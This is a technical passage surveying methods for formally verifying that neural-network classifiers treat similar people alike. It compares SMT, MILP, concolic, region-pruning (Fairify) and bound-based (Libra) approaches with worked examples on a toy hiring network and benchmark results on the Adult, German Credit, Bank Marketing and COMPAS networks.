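Khedr and Shoukry make a similar slip in print. They define two people as similar if they differ by *at most* δᵢ in each attribute, but their formula for the set of counterexamples requires a difference of *less than* δᵢ. The basic property requires δᵢ to be zero for unprotected attributes, so no pair could satisfy the printed formula, and every network would pass.

*DeepGemini*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, makes the opposite choice for networks with one output per class. Its specification requires both copies to give the same class a strictly higher value than all the others. If two classes tie for the highest value in both copies, the verifier reports a violation even when the network would break both ties the same way. Running the network on the pair would expose this error.

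Methods also differ in how they handle categorical attributes. Khedr and Shoukry divide the domain into regions, each with a fixed combination of categorical values, and run their verifier on each region. This rules out invalid combinations, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of categorical attributes, which they acknowledge can become a bottleneck. Benussi and colleagues avoid this division because their solver accepts integer variables directly.

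### Splitting on each ReLU

An SMT-based verifier works much like the hand calculation. Each ReLU is either on, so that its output h equals its input z, or off, so that h is zero. Once the solver has fixed a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which standard methods solve quickly.

The search is difficult because there are so many combinations of cases. A network with 50 hidden units has 100 ReLUs in its dual version, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers avoid most of them by fixing one ReLU at a time and abandoning a branch as soon as its constraints contradict each other. In the hiring network, the first layer alone rules out the fourth case, so the solver doesn't have to consider its outputs.

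Biswas and Rajan's Fairify divides the domain and prunes the network, then uses the general-purpose SMT solver Z3. Xie and colleagues instead give their two-copy network to Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks that modifies the simplex algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLUs. They tested networks with four hidden layers, training ten for each combination of size and dataset. They trained half of the networks on a version of the data with built-in bias and the other half on a version without it. For German Credit, they checked whether age affects the decision for people who have a house, and for COMPAS, whether race affects the decision for females under 25.

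| Dataset | Hidden units | Biased data: average time | Biased data: networks with a violation | Fair data: average time | Fair data: networks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 40 | 0.42 s | 7 of 10 | 0.64 s | 3 of 10 |
| German Credit | 80 | 0.34 s | 9 of 10 | 2.54 s | 3 of 10 |
| German Credit | 120 | 1.23 s | 10 of 10 | 14.65 s | 5 of 10 |
| COMPAS | 40 | 1.91 s | 8 of 10 | 0.16 s | 1 of 10 |
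| COMPAS | 80 | 37.0 s | 10 of 10 | 69.68 s | 3 of 10 |
| COMPAS | 120 | 225.96 s | 10 of 10 | 213.34 s | 2 of 10 |

In all 120 cases, Marabou either proved that there was no violating pair or found one. But on COMPAS, tripling the number of hidden units made the search over a hundred times slower, even though the queries covered only part of the domain. Fair training data also does not guarantee a fair network, since 17 of the 60 networks trained on it had a violating pair.

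DeepGemini can also estimate how much of the domain is fair. When it finds a violating pair in a region, or gets no answer, it cuts the region in half and checks each half. The total size of the regions it proves fair gives a lower bound on the fair share of the domain. Xie and colleagues found that no method they tried for choosing which attribute to cut consistently beat choosing at random. They ran the tool for 30 minutes on each COMPAS network with five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. On average it proved about 51% of the domain fair, compared with 27% for Libra, an earlier tool that uses approximations. Libra spent most of its time on preliminary analysis and could not finish a network with 150 hidden units.

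The verifier used by Khedr and Shoukry combines case splits with a relaxation, a simpler problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRiNN*, describe how it works. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3. The verifier replaces the bent ReLU curve with a triangle:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ 0.75(z + 1).

At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.75. Relaxing every undecided ReLU in this way makes the whole problem linear. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the verifier can close the branch without splitting the remaining ReLUs. If it has a solution, the verifier finds a ReLU whose value in that solution is far from its true output, fixes it as on or off, and solves the problem again. It gives priority to ReLUs near the input, because fixing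 them tightens the limits on ReLUs in later layers.

On a robustness benchmark of handwritten digits, where each query allowed only small changes to one image, this verifier handled networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs and was on average 1.85 times as fast as Marabou. For fairness, Khedr and Shoukry used networks with two hidden layers of 20 units each, or 30 for German Credit. They chose these sizes for accuracy, so they don't show how large a network the verifier can handle. With ordinary training, the share of regions without a violating pair was 1.77% for Adult, 14.81% for German Credit, 34.16% for the law students and 47.22% for COMPAS.

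### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) consists of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a quantity to maximize or minimize. It can express a ReLU's two cases with a variable that is either 0 or 1. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, write the ReLU's input as

z = h − r, with h ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0,

where h is the ReLU's output and r is whatever the ReLU cuts off. A binary variable b then forces one of the two to be zero: h if b = 1, and r if b = 0. An input of −0.2 therefore gives h = 0 and r = 0.2. Without b, the solver could also choose h = 1 and r = 1.2, and so give the hidden unit a value that the real network never produces.

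MILP solvers use branch and bound. They let the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a bound on the best possible answer. They then branch by fixing binary variables one by one, and discard every branch whose bound is no better than a solution they already have.

A MILP maximizes an objective, so it suits ε-δ fairness, where Benussi and colleagues look for the largest gap between two similar people's scores. Both people are variables in the program and can lie anywhere in the domain.

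The largest gap between outputs is not enough to determine whether any labels differ. In the hiring network, the largest gap between a woman's output and a matching man's is 0.6. It occurs in 21 of the 30 pairs, but the man and woman get different labels in only five of those. To check labels, the program needs extra constraints that put the two outputs on opposite sides of the threshold.

Many networks compute the score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns the network's final output into a number between 0 and 1. A query about labels can leave the sigmoid out, because the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sigmoid's input exceeds 0. A query about gaps between scores must include it, because the same change in input can change the score by different amounts. The score rises by 0.23 when the input goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.004 when it goes from 5 to 6. Benussi and colleagues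 therefore enclose the sigmoid between two functions made of straight segments. With 32 grid points, the error is around 10⁻⁵. ReLUs need no approximation, since they already consist of straight segments.

They also approximate the Mahalanobis distance, because its formula contains squares. They replace the set of pairs within distance ε with a larger set that linear constraints can describe. Both approximations can only raise the computed maximum, so a certificate remains sound. But a large maximum may come from a pair farther apart than ε.

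The method's main practical advantage is that it can stop early. The solver keeps a lower and an upper limit on the answer throughout the run, and the upper limit is a valid guarantee whenever the run ends. A yes-or-no query that runs out of time gives no such partial result. Benussi and colleagues stopped the solver after 180 seconds. Most of their networks had one to four hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, but they also obtained non-trivial limits on crime-rate data for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units each. The limits rose with network size, and the researchers attribute this mainly to the solver having too little time to tighten them.

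Akash and colleagues compared a MILP with Fairify on 20 networks for Adult and Bank Marketing, with 10 to 318 neurons, and limited the solver to 100 seconds. They counted a violation when changing the protected attributes moved the score by more than 0.05. In 17 of the 20 networks, the MILP found more violations than Fairify and found its first one sooner. On the first Adult network, the MILP took half a second on average, against 81.5 seconds for Fairify. In five networks, only the MILP found violations. They also noticed that Z3's violating pairs tend to lie close together, while the MILP's come from different parts of the domain.

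This favors MILP for finding violations, but it is not a clean comparison of solvers, because Fairify spends much of its time dividing the domain and pruning the network. The study is weaker evidence about proofs. Akash and colleagues say they certified two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair, but their own results list violations that Fairify found in both. In BM7, Fairify found an average of 8.4 violations per run, and the first one in each run typically had scores in four separate groups, too far apart to fit within 0.05. A correct proof of fairness is impossible for such a network, so the MILP runs presumably ended without finding a violation.

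Their printed formula has another weakness. It compares the largest output of each copy, which works for these networks because they have a single output. In a network with one output per class, the outputs could change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. This would reverse the decision, but the largest output would still be 0.6, so the formula would give a difference of zero.

### Following one path at a time

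PyFair searches by concolic testing, which combines *concrete* and *symbolic* execution. It runs the dual network on an actual input and records a formula for each condition evaluated, such as whether a ReLU is on or off. Together, these conditions define a path. PyFair then reverses one condition, keeps the ones before it, and uses an SMT solver to look for an input that satisfies them all. If one exists, PyFair runs it next, and its path adds new conditions to the queue. If none exists, that path is impossible. The search ends when the two labels differ or the queue is empty.

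On the hiring network, the search could start with a woman and a man who each have a score of 5 and no experience. The second hidden unit is off for both, and both get the job. Reversing the condition on the man's unit might lead to a pair with a score of 5 and one year of experience, who also both get the job. The man's output is positive on this new path, so the search reverses that condition next, and the solver looks for a pair on the same path in which the man is rejected. The only whole-number solution is a score of 1 and no experience, which is a violating pair.

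Huang and colleagues ran several experiments on 25 benchmark networks from Fairify: 12 for Adult, 8 for Bank Marketing and 5 for German Credit. In the best-known one, they found violating pairs in 23 of the 25 networks, while Fairify found them in 19. That search used PyCT, the tool PyFair is built on, and not the dual network. PyCT starts from one applicant at a time and varies only the protected attribute. They supplied 1,500 applicants for each network and divided the work among 30 parallel processes.

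The time limits were also unequal. Fairify stopped after 1,800 seconds, while the longest PyCT run took 60,809 seconds, or nearly 17 hours. Of PyCT's 23 successes, 20 came within 1,800 seconds, so under the same limit it would have led by one network. The tools still complement each other, since PyCT found violations in five networks where Fairify found none, and Fairify found one in a German Credit network, GC4, where PyCT did not. On GC4, PyCT ran 15,000 solver queries starting from 1,500 different applicants, and all came back UNSAT, so none of those applicants led to a violating pair, although such a pair existed elsewhere in the domain.

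The dual network removes this dependence on a list of applicants. Huang and colleagues tested it on the 17 Adult and German Credit networks, allowing several protected attributes to change together, and found violating pairs in all except GC4 and GC5. Many searches were short, with three of the Adult networks taking under 17 seconds each, but one German Credit network took over 11 hours. Searches were often faster than PyCT's, perhaps partly because changing race, age and sex together gives many more chances for the label to change.

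They also examined a network trained on the Adult dataset before and after three kinds of retraining meant to reduce discrimination. In random tests, the share of inputs that showed discrimination fell from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair still found a violating pair in every retrained network, taking four to seven hours for each.

Proving fairness was much harder. Huang and colleagues made the five German Credit networks certain to be fair by setting all weights leaving the protected input, age, to zero. They gave PyFair 1,800 seconds to check each network.

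| Network | Hidden units | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC1 | 50 | no answer | 1,800 s |
| GC2 | 100 | no answer | 1,800 s |
| GC3 | 9 | proved fair | 1,798 s |
| GC4 | 10 | proved fair | 40 s |
| GC5 | 124 | no answer | 1,800 s |

PyFair succeeded only on the two smallest networks, and it finished one of them just two seconds before the time limit. A person can see at once that these networks are fair, because age has no effect on any hidden unit and so the two copies always compute the same values. PyFair does not use this fact. It treats the two copies as one larger network and has to rule out a disagreement separately on every path.

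## Dividing the input space in advance and pruning the network

Exact solvers scale poorly with the number of on-off combinations in a network's ReLUs. Fairify, a tool by Biswas and Rajan, is designed to remove most of these combinations before the solver starts. Many hidden units in a trained network are on for some people and off for others, but among people who are fairly alike, many of the same units are off for everyone. Those units don't affect the decisions for that group and can be deleted. Fairify therefore divides the input domain into small regions. For each region, it deletes the units that are off throughout and passes the remaining network to the Z3 solver.

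### Cutting the domain into a grid

The user sets a maximum attribute size, m. If an attribute ranges from l to u and this range is wider than m, Fairify cuts it into ⌈(u − l)/m⌉ slices, where the brackets mean rounding up. Other attributes stay whole, as a single slice. Each region combines one slice from every attribute, so the number of regions is the product of the numbers of slices.

For the hiring network, a maximum size of 3 cuts the scores into 1–3 and 4–5, and the years of experience into 0–2 and 3–5. Sex stays whole. This gives four regions:

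| | 0–2 years | 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–3 | 9 pairs, 3 violations | 9 pairs, 3 violations |
| Scores 4–5 | 6 pairs, no violations | 6 pairs, no violations |

If the grid had also divided the input space by sex, each of the eight regions would contain only women or only men, so no region would contain a pair to compare. The solver would return UNSAT for all eight, and the user would take this as proof that the network is fair, even though it has six violations. Every region must therefore include the protected attribute's full range of values.

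The same applies to an attribute with a tolerance, which Biswas and Rajan call relaxed. If people up to five years apart in age count as similar, but one region ends at age 39 and the next begins at 40, the search never compares a woman of 38 with a man of 41. Fairify therefore does not split relaxed attributes, but its published pseudo-code does not exempt protected attributes from splitting. This does not affect the main results, because the protected attributes there have only a few values: five codes for race, two for sex and, as Kim and colleagues mention, two for age in Bank Marketing. If the protected attribute were age in single years, the pseudo-code as printed could miss violations.

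Biswas and Rajan used a maximum size of 100 for Bank Marketing and German Credit, which gave 510 and 201 regions respectively. They used 10 for Adult, which gave 16,000 regions.

### Deleting units that are always off

For each hidden unit, Fairify calculates how low and how high the unit's weighted sum can go within the region. Let the unit's incoming values have lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, with weights wᵢ and bias b. Then

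- upper limit = (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the negative weights) + b
- lower limit = (sum of wᵢlᵢ over the positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over the negative weights) + b

Fairify uses interval arithmetic to find upper and lower limits on the weighted sum entering each ReLU. To get the upper limit, it takes the largest incoming value where the weight is positive and the smallest where the weight is negative. If the upper limit is zero or less, the ReLU always outputs zero, so Fairify deletes the unit. If the lower limit is above zero, the ReLU never changes the sum, so Fairify keeps the unit but removes its ReLU.

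The second hidden unit of the hiring network has the weighted sum −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃, where x₁ is the score, x₂ is sex and x₃ is experience. Its limits depend heavily on the region:

| Region | Lower limit | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | −1.0 | 2.5 | can be on or off |
| Scores 4–5, no experience | −1.0 | −0.1 | always off |
| Scores 1–2, 4–5 years | 1.2 | 2.5 | always on |

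In the second row, Fairify can delete the unit. The first hidden unit is always on, so the output becomes 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.24x₃, which is at least 1.6 in this region. The solver has no cases left to split and can immediately establish that everyone in the region gets the job. In the third row, the output is also a single linear formula, but this region contains violations. The solver therefore still has to check each region after pruning, although the check is easier.

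The limits cover women and men together, so the query can use the same pruned network for both copies. Biswas and Rajan call this step sound pruning. It does not change the output for anyone in the region, so the solver's result for the pruned network also holds for the original network in that region.

The limits get looser in later layers because interval arithmetic treats a layer's units as if they varied independently. After the ReLUs, the two hidden units of the hiring network range from 2 to 16.5 and from 0 to 2.5. The output is 0.2h₁ − h₂, so its calculated limits are −2.1 and 3.3, while the real outputs of the 60 possible people lie between −0.80 and 2.52. No applicant can produce an output of −2.1, because h₁ is smallest only with no experience and h₂ is largest only with five years of it. The looser limits make it harder to prove that units deep in a network are always off.

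Fairify runs a small solver query on each remaining unit, one layer at a time, to find some of the removable units that interval arithmetic misses. The solver checks whether the unit's weighted sum can reach zero when the previous layer's values may lie anywhere within their limits. If the result is UNSAT, the sum cannot reach zero, and Fairify deletes the unit. These queries are fast because they contain no ReLUs and involve only one layer.

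Biswas and Rajan say that this step finds inactive units that the intervals do not, but it is hard to see how from the published description alone. When each incoming value has a separate range, the interval formula already gives the exact maximum of the weighted sum, so a solver with the same ranges cannot find a lower one. The query can help only if it starts from tighter limits or includes some relation between the incoming values.

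Even so, sound pruning can make a query much smaller. In one region of AC3, an Adult network with 50 hidden units and one output unit, it removed 44 of the 51 units (86.27%). That left six hidden units, or 12 across the two copies of the network, and reduced the number of on-off combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to at most 2¹² (4,096).

### Deleting units that are probably off

If Z3 cannot resolve a region within its time limit, Fairify prunes again, this time without proof. It runs the network on 1,000 random valid inputs and lists the units that were never active. It compares these with the other units in the same layer and deletes those whose magnitude is below the 5th percentile of the others. (The pseudo-code does not make clear how this comparison works, since it uses positive values and a unit that was never active has none.) Fairify then runs Z3 again on the smaller network.

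Testing 1,000 inputs can easily miss a unit that is rarely on. A unit that is on for one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of staying off for all 1,000. In a region with a billion possible people, that unit still affects the calculation for 100,000 of them.

Deleting a hidden unit can remove the behavior that the verifier is meant to detect. Without its second hidden unit, the hiring network would output 0.2h₁, which is always positive, so everyone would get the job and all six violations would disappear. Fairify would not delete this unit from the whole domain, because it comes on too often. But a unit that rarely comes on can cause discrimination in the same way, and once it is deleted, the solver can return UNSAT for a region that contains violations. Deletion can also create false violations if the unit had been offsetting an effect of sex elsewhere in the network. Running the reported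 pair through the original network would expose a false violation, but an UNSAT result on a heuristically pruned network does not prove that the original has no violations in that region.

Biswas and Rajan anticipate this objection and reply that the developer can deploy the pruned network, so that the verified network is also the one that makes the decisions. They report that heuristic pruning caused no loss of accuracy.

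The reply works, but because Fairify prunes separately for each region, the deployed system would consist of many small networks and would have to pick the right one for each applicant. The guarantee would still hold because the regions never split the protected attribute, so two people who differ only in sex always fall in the same region and get the same small network. However, only someone who can replace the system has this option. An auditor cannot use a proof about the pruned networks to determine whether a lender's present network discriminates. This is true even if pruning leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy is measured on recorded people, and a pruned unit that is rarely active may matter only for people who are not in the data.

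### From regions to a verdict

The rule for combining the regional results is simple but lopsided:

- If one region is SAT, the whole network is unfair.
- If every region is UNSAT, the whole network is fair on the domain.
- If no region is SAT but at least one is unknown, the answer for the whole network is unknown.

In the four-region grid above, the user could stop after one low-score region, but UNSAT results for the two high-score regions would not settle the overall question.

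Fairify keeps checking regions after it finds the first violation, because each region's result is useful on its own. An UNSAT result certifies that the network is fair within that region, and a SAT result shows the developer where to look for violations. Bank Marketing network BM3, for example, had violating pairs in 27 regions and none in 108 others. Biswas and Rajan suggest using these results to improve the training data or repair the network, though they leave the repair to future work. A SAT region can also contain pairs that are treated fairly, as six of the nine pairs are in each of the hiring network's two SAT regions.

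Fairify also shuffles the regions, so that a run that stops early has checked regions from different parts of the domain. Two runs can therefore give different results. Biswas and Rajan found violating pairs in four regions of the Adult network AC2, while Akash and colleagues ran Fairify on the same network and found an average of 0.6 violations per run.

### Results on 25 networks

The 25 benchmark networks are BM1 to BM8 for Bank Marketing, GC1 to GC5 for German Credit and AC1 to AC12 for Adult. Most come from public notebooks on Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and models, and the rest from earlier research. Each network has between 9 and 300 hidden units. The software engineering conference ICSE (2023) lists the networks, code and results as a public package.

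Z3 had 100 seconds for each region, and another 100 if heuristic pruning was needed. The total time limit for each network was 30 minutes. The main results used age as the protected attribute for Bank Marketing, the coded sex column for German Credit, and race for Adult. Fairify found a violating pair in 19 networks, reported the other six as unknown, and proved none fair.

The table shows ten of the networks. The last column gives the average share of units that sound pruning removed.

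| Network | Hidden units | Regions tried | SAT | UNSAT | Unknown | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM4 | 300 | 37 of 510 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 91% |
| BM6 | 18 | 510 of 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 76% |
| BM8 | 124 | 23 of 510 | 0 | 16 | 7 | 79% |
| GC3 | 9 | 201 of 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 69% |
| GC4 | 10 | 201 of 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 63% |
| GC5 | 124 | 12 of 201 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 59% |
| AC3 | 50 | 23 of 16,000 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
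| AC4 | 200 | 8 of 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 67% |
| AC9 | 12 | 741 of 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 19% |
| AC11 | 40 | 9 of 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11% |

The lack of fairness proofs is partly due to the benchmark. With the same protected attributes, the PyCT search by Huang and colleagues found violating pairs in all the unknown networks except GC5. At least 24 of the 25 networks are therefore unfair, so no correct tool could have proved them fair. In GC5, Kim and colleagues found violations for age, but none of these studies found one for sex. Fairify settled every region of BM6, GC3 and GC4 in about 12 minutes or less, so it can probably prove fairness for a fair network of that size. On Adult, however, it always covered less than 5% of the grid.

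Heuristic pruning contributed little to these results. Across all 25 networks, Fairify tried 3,020 regions, resorted to heuristic pruning in 182, and reached a verdict in 48 of those. None of the 19 findings of unfairness depends on the heuristic, because each unfair network had more SAT regions than verdicts from heuristic pruning, so at least one violation in each was found with sound pruning alone.

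### A violating pair from AC3

Biswas and Rajan print one violating pair in full. It comes from the AC3 region described above, which covers people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. After sound pruning, Z3 found the pair in 21.47 seconds. Both people are 89 and work 59 hours a week, but the network gives them different labels.

The text describes the pair as two people of different races, one with a good credit rating and one with a bad one, which does not quite match the numbers. The Adult dataset is about income, not credit. The two people have the same race code and differ in the ninth value, which is sex in the dataset's usual column order.

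The pair may also be impossible. If the file numbers its categories alphabetically, as is common with this dataset, both people are listed as husbands, including the woman. Both also have a bachelor's degree in one column and the education level of a master's degree in another. Fairify's query gives each attribute its own range but does not restrict which values can occur together. The pair violates the property on the domain Fairify was given, but that domain may include people who cannot exist.

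### Where the difficulty lies

As a baseline, Biswas and Rajan ran Z3 on the networks without regions or pruning, allowing 30 hours for each. It gave an answer for one of the 25 networks, AC6. They then divided the input domain into regions but still did not prune the networks, and the outcome was the same.

They conclude that the structure of the networks causes more of the difficulty than the size of the domain. Smaller regions contain fewer people, but as long as all the ReLUs remain in the query, Z3 still has to work out which of them can switch. Interval arithmetic provides much of this information in a single pass over the weights. The experiment does not include pruning without regions. That would probably achieve little, since few units are likely to be off for everyone in the domain, and neither unit in the hiring network is.

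The number of units left after pruning explains the results better than the network's original size. BM4 is the largest network in the benchmark, but pruning leaves about 27 of its 300 hidden units, and Fairify settled 31 of the 37 regions it tried. AC11 has 40 hidden units, but about 36 remain after pruning, and Fairify settled none of the regions it tried.

Biswas and Rajan reran the six networks whose results were unknown, doubling the time limits to 200 seconds for each attempt and an hour in total. They also reduced the maximum attribute size from 100 to 10 for Bank Marketing and German Credit, and from 10 to 6 for Adult.

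| Network | Units removed before | Units removed after | SAT / UNSAT / unknown regions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM8 | 79% | 85% | 4 / 37 / 7 | unfair |
| GC5 | 59% | 60% | 0 / 3 / 9 | unknown |
| AC4 | 67% | 92% | 15 / 4 / 5 | unfair |
| AC7 | 59% | 77% | 0 / 15 / 6 | unknown |
| AC11 | 11% | 21% | 0 / 0 / 9 | unknown |
| AC12 | 29% | 41% | 3 / 26 / 6 | unfair |

Three of the six now had a verdict. With the smaller regions, pruning left AC4 with about 16 hidden units instead of 66. The longer time limit seems to have mattered less there, because the solver averaged 97 seconds on the soundly pruned network, below even the old limit. GC5 got twice the time and much smaller regions, but pruning hardly improved and the regional results stayed the same.

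PyCT confirmed that AC12 violates fairness by finding a violating pair in the original network. Without that pair, the finding would be less secure than the others. AC12 has three SAT regions and three verdicts from heuristic pruning, so all three violations may have come from a network pruned without proof that the deletions were safe.

Fairify clearly outperforms plain Z3, but the evaluation gives little evidence of how it compares with solvers built for neural networks. Biswas and Rajan tried several of these through the DNNV framework, but it accepted only queries with a single network input. They did not test the two-copy construction, which gets around this restriction, so a specialized solver might have done as well without a grid.

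### Relaxed and targeted questions

Biswas and Rajan also tried two relaxed queries on each dataset. For Adult, one treated people as similar regardless of marital status, and the other allowed ages to differ by a few years. For German Credit, one allowed credit amounts to differ slightly. With smaller regions and up to an hour per network, Fairify found violations in 21 of the 25 networks on the first set of queries and in 22 on the second.

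These verdicts mostly followed from earlier results, in which Fairify had found violations of the weaker basic property in 22 networks. But the queries show that the method still works when the two people can differ in more ways.

Biswas and Rajan report more SAT regions than before and attribute the increase to the stricter property. The raw counts do not isolate that property's effect, because the runs were also longer and used smaller regions, so Fairify checked many more of them. For GC3, the number of SAT regions rose from 195 to 2,026 on the first relaxed query, while their share of the regions checked fell from 97% to 75%.

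The targeted queries are more informative about the networks, because a network can discriminate somewhere in the domain and still be fair within the target. The targets for Adult were people aged 30 to 35 and people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. For Bank Marketing, one target was entrepreneurs with a personal loan. Fairify again found violations in 21 and 22 of the 25 networks. The discrimination in these networks is therefore not confined to extreme cases, such as 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

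## Bounding outputs and splitting only where needed

Fairify divides the domain into regions without first checking which will be hard to verify, then runs a solver on every region it tries. An alternative is to compute output bounds, which are guaranteed to contain every output the network can give in a region. In the simplest version, the verifier computes these bounds once for each protected group. If the women's and men's bounds both lie above the threshold, everyone in the region gets the job, and if both lie below it, nobody does. In either case, the region contains no violating pair. When the bounds straddle the threshold, the verifier cuts the region in two and repeats the check on each half. Easy parts of the domain therefore stay in large pieces, and the cuts are concentrated where outputs are near the threshold.

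Checking each region then takes a few passes of arithmetic through the network instead of a search over on-off combinations. The method depends on tight bounds, because bounds can be too loose to show whether a region is fair.

### Replacing a ReLU with two straight lines

Interval arithmetic, which Fairify uses to find units that are always off, also gives output bounds. For women in the hiring network, it bounds the output between −1.4 and 3.2, while the actual outputs range from −0.20 to 2.52. The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that more experience raises h₁ and h₂ together, and that the two effects nearly cancel in the output.

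Symbolic methods keep this connection by writing each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs. For women, h₁ is always on and equals 2x₁ + 1.2x₃, where x₁ is the score and x₃ is the years of experience. The weighted sum entering h₂ is z = −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃, which ranges from −1 to 1.8. Since z can be negative or positive, the ReLU can be off or on, and no single linear formula gives its output over the whole range.

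Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph of such a ReLU in straight lines, like the triangle in Khedr and Shoukry's verifier. DeepPoly and Neurify, two symbolic methods, keep the triangle's upper side but use only one lower line. If z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the upper line gives

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₂ among women, this is h₂ ≤ 0.643(z + 1). The two methods differ in the lower line. DeepPoly uses h ≥ z if u is larger than −l and h ≥ 0 otherwise, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. Neurify uses a line parallel to the upper one, h ≥ uz/(u − l). The table shows the range each method allows for h₂ at three values of z.

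| z | True output | Interval arithmetic | DeepPoly | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 | −1 to 0 | −0.64 to 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.64 | 0 to 0.64 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 to 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.16 to 1.8 |

At the left end, both lower lines fall below zero, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Elsewhere, the lines bound the output much more tightly than the interval does.

Kim and colleagues use Neurify's lines for the hiring network. With these lines in place of h₂, a woman's output lies between 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643 and 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃. Experience has almost no weight in these formulas because its effects through the two units nearly cancel before any input values are substituted. The bounds are now −0.20 and 2.64, close to the real range.

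*BaB-prob* (2025) notes that only a ReLU that can be both on and off within a region needs a relaxation. Every other ReLU keeps its exact formula. Smaller regions have fewer ReLUs that can switch, so splitting a region tightens the bounds. Much of the calculation can run in parallel, which suits graphics processors.

### Libra's two passes

Caterina Urban and three colleagues presented the first version of Libra in 2020. Mazzucato and Urban (2021) explain and extend it in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. Libra uses bounds to prepare for an exact analysis. A forward pass cuts the domain into regions with few open ReLUs, which can be on for some people in the region and off for others. A backward pass then looks for every violation in each region. The user sets two budget parameters. U is the largest number of open ReLUs a region may have,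 and L is the smallest width to which Libra will cut a region.

The forward pass starts with the whole domain and works as follows:

1. Compute bounds for everyone in the region, women and men together.
2. If the bounds allow only one label, declare the region fair.
3. Otherwise, count the open ReLUs. If there are at most U, send the region to the backward pass.
4. If there are more than U, halve the region along a randomly chosen unprotected attribute and start again on each half.
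5. If the region is already too narrow to halve, exclude it from the analysis.

Mazzucato and Urban illustrate the budget with a toy network that has four ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1, the second of which is protected. They set U to 2 and L to 0.25. The whole domain has three open ReLUs, so Libra halves it along the first input. The lower half has one open ReLU and goes to the backward pass. The upper half still has too many, so Libra halves it again. The piece from 0.5 to 0.75 has two open ReLUs and qualifies, but the piece from 0.75 to 1 has three and is too narrow to cut.

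Libra therefore analyzes 75% of the domain. Raising U to 3 lets it analyze the remaining quarter. The backward pass then certifies the lower half and finds violations when the first input is above about 0.53, which is 45.76% of the domain.

In the hiring network, only h₂ is open on the whole domain, so with U = 1 the forward pass makes no cuts. The backward pass starts from the two possible decisions, an output above zero or at most zero, and works back towards the inputs. At each open ReLU, it follows the "on" and "off" cases separately. Each case gives a polyhedron, a set defined by linear inequalities.

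Let a be the score and c the years of experience. Working backwards, one finds that a woman gets the job if c < 3.75a and a man gets it if c < 3.75(a − 1). Libra then drops sex from the description and looks for points that belong both to an accepted set and to a rejected one. These points satisfy

3.75(a − 1) ≤ c < 3.75a.

This band contains all six violating pairs and no others, so the backward pass describes them all at once.

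Libra also reports the biased share of the domain, but only as an estimate, because it measures a box drawn around each biased set. If scores and years can be fractions, the band above covers about 16% of the domain, but a single box around it covers a third.

U limits the amount of computation in the backward pass, since each additional open ReLU can double the number of cases. With U = 5, a region has at most 32 on-off combinations.

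Many regions also share an activation pattern, a record of which ReLUs are on, off or open. The 2020 version groups regions by pattern, merging a pattern with another that leaves more ReLUs open, and runs the backward pass once for each group. This can save work, but that version had to check the regions in a group one after another, so one large group could keep a single processor busy while the others were idle. The later version repeats the backward pass where necessary to check the regions in parallel. In one example, this cut the time from about 22 minutes to 5.

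### Combining bounds and widening the coverage

Libra can compute the bounds for its forward pass with several methods, called abstract domains. The 2020 version offered interval arithmetic, DeepPoly and a symbolic method that gives each open ReLU a new variable between 0 and u. Mazzucato and Urban added Neurify and then a reduced product, which runs methods side by side and shares their bounds for each unit between them. If one method puts a weighted sum between −0.5 and 1.5 and another puts it between −0.2 and 1.8, both can continue with −0.2 to 1.5, which also tightens their relaxations of that ReLU.

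Libra was tested on five small networks for the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, L = 0.5 and U = 5. The percentages are the share of the input space that Libra could analyze, including any part where it found bias. The combined method uses DeepPoly, Neurify and the symbolic method.

| ReLUs | Hidden layers | Interval arithmetic | Best single method | Combined method | Time for combined method |
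|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 5 units | 96.81% | 98.72% | 99.44% | 4 min 40 s |
| 12 | 4 of 3 units | 69.10% | 76.70% | 77.29% | 2 min 30 s |
| 20 | 4 of 5 units | 41.01% | 56.11% | 68.23% | 8 min 9 s |
| 40 | 4 of 10 units | 0.35% | 41.22% | 51.18% | 38 min 27 s |
| 45 | 9 of 5 units | 1.74% | 51.21% | 55.53% | 6 min 22 s |

Interval arithmetic almost fails on the two largest networks, where the combined method still covers more than half of the input space. The combined method takes little extra time. On the 40-ReLU network, it took about a minute longer than DeepPoly alone and covered 12 percentage points more of the input space. Tighter bounds leave fewer regions for the backward pass, which offsets some of the extra work.

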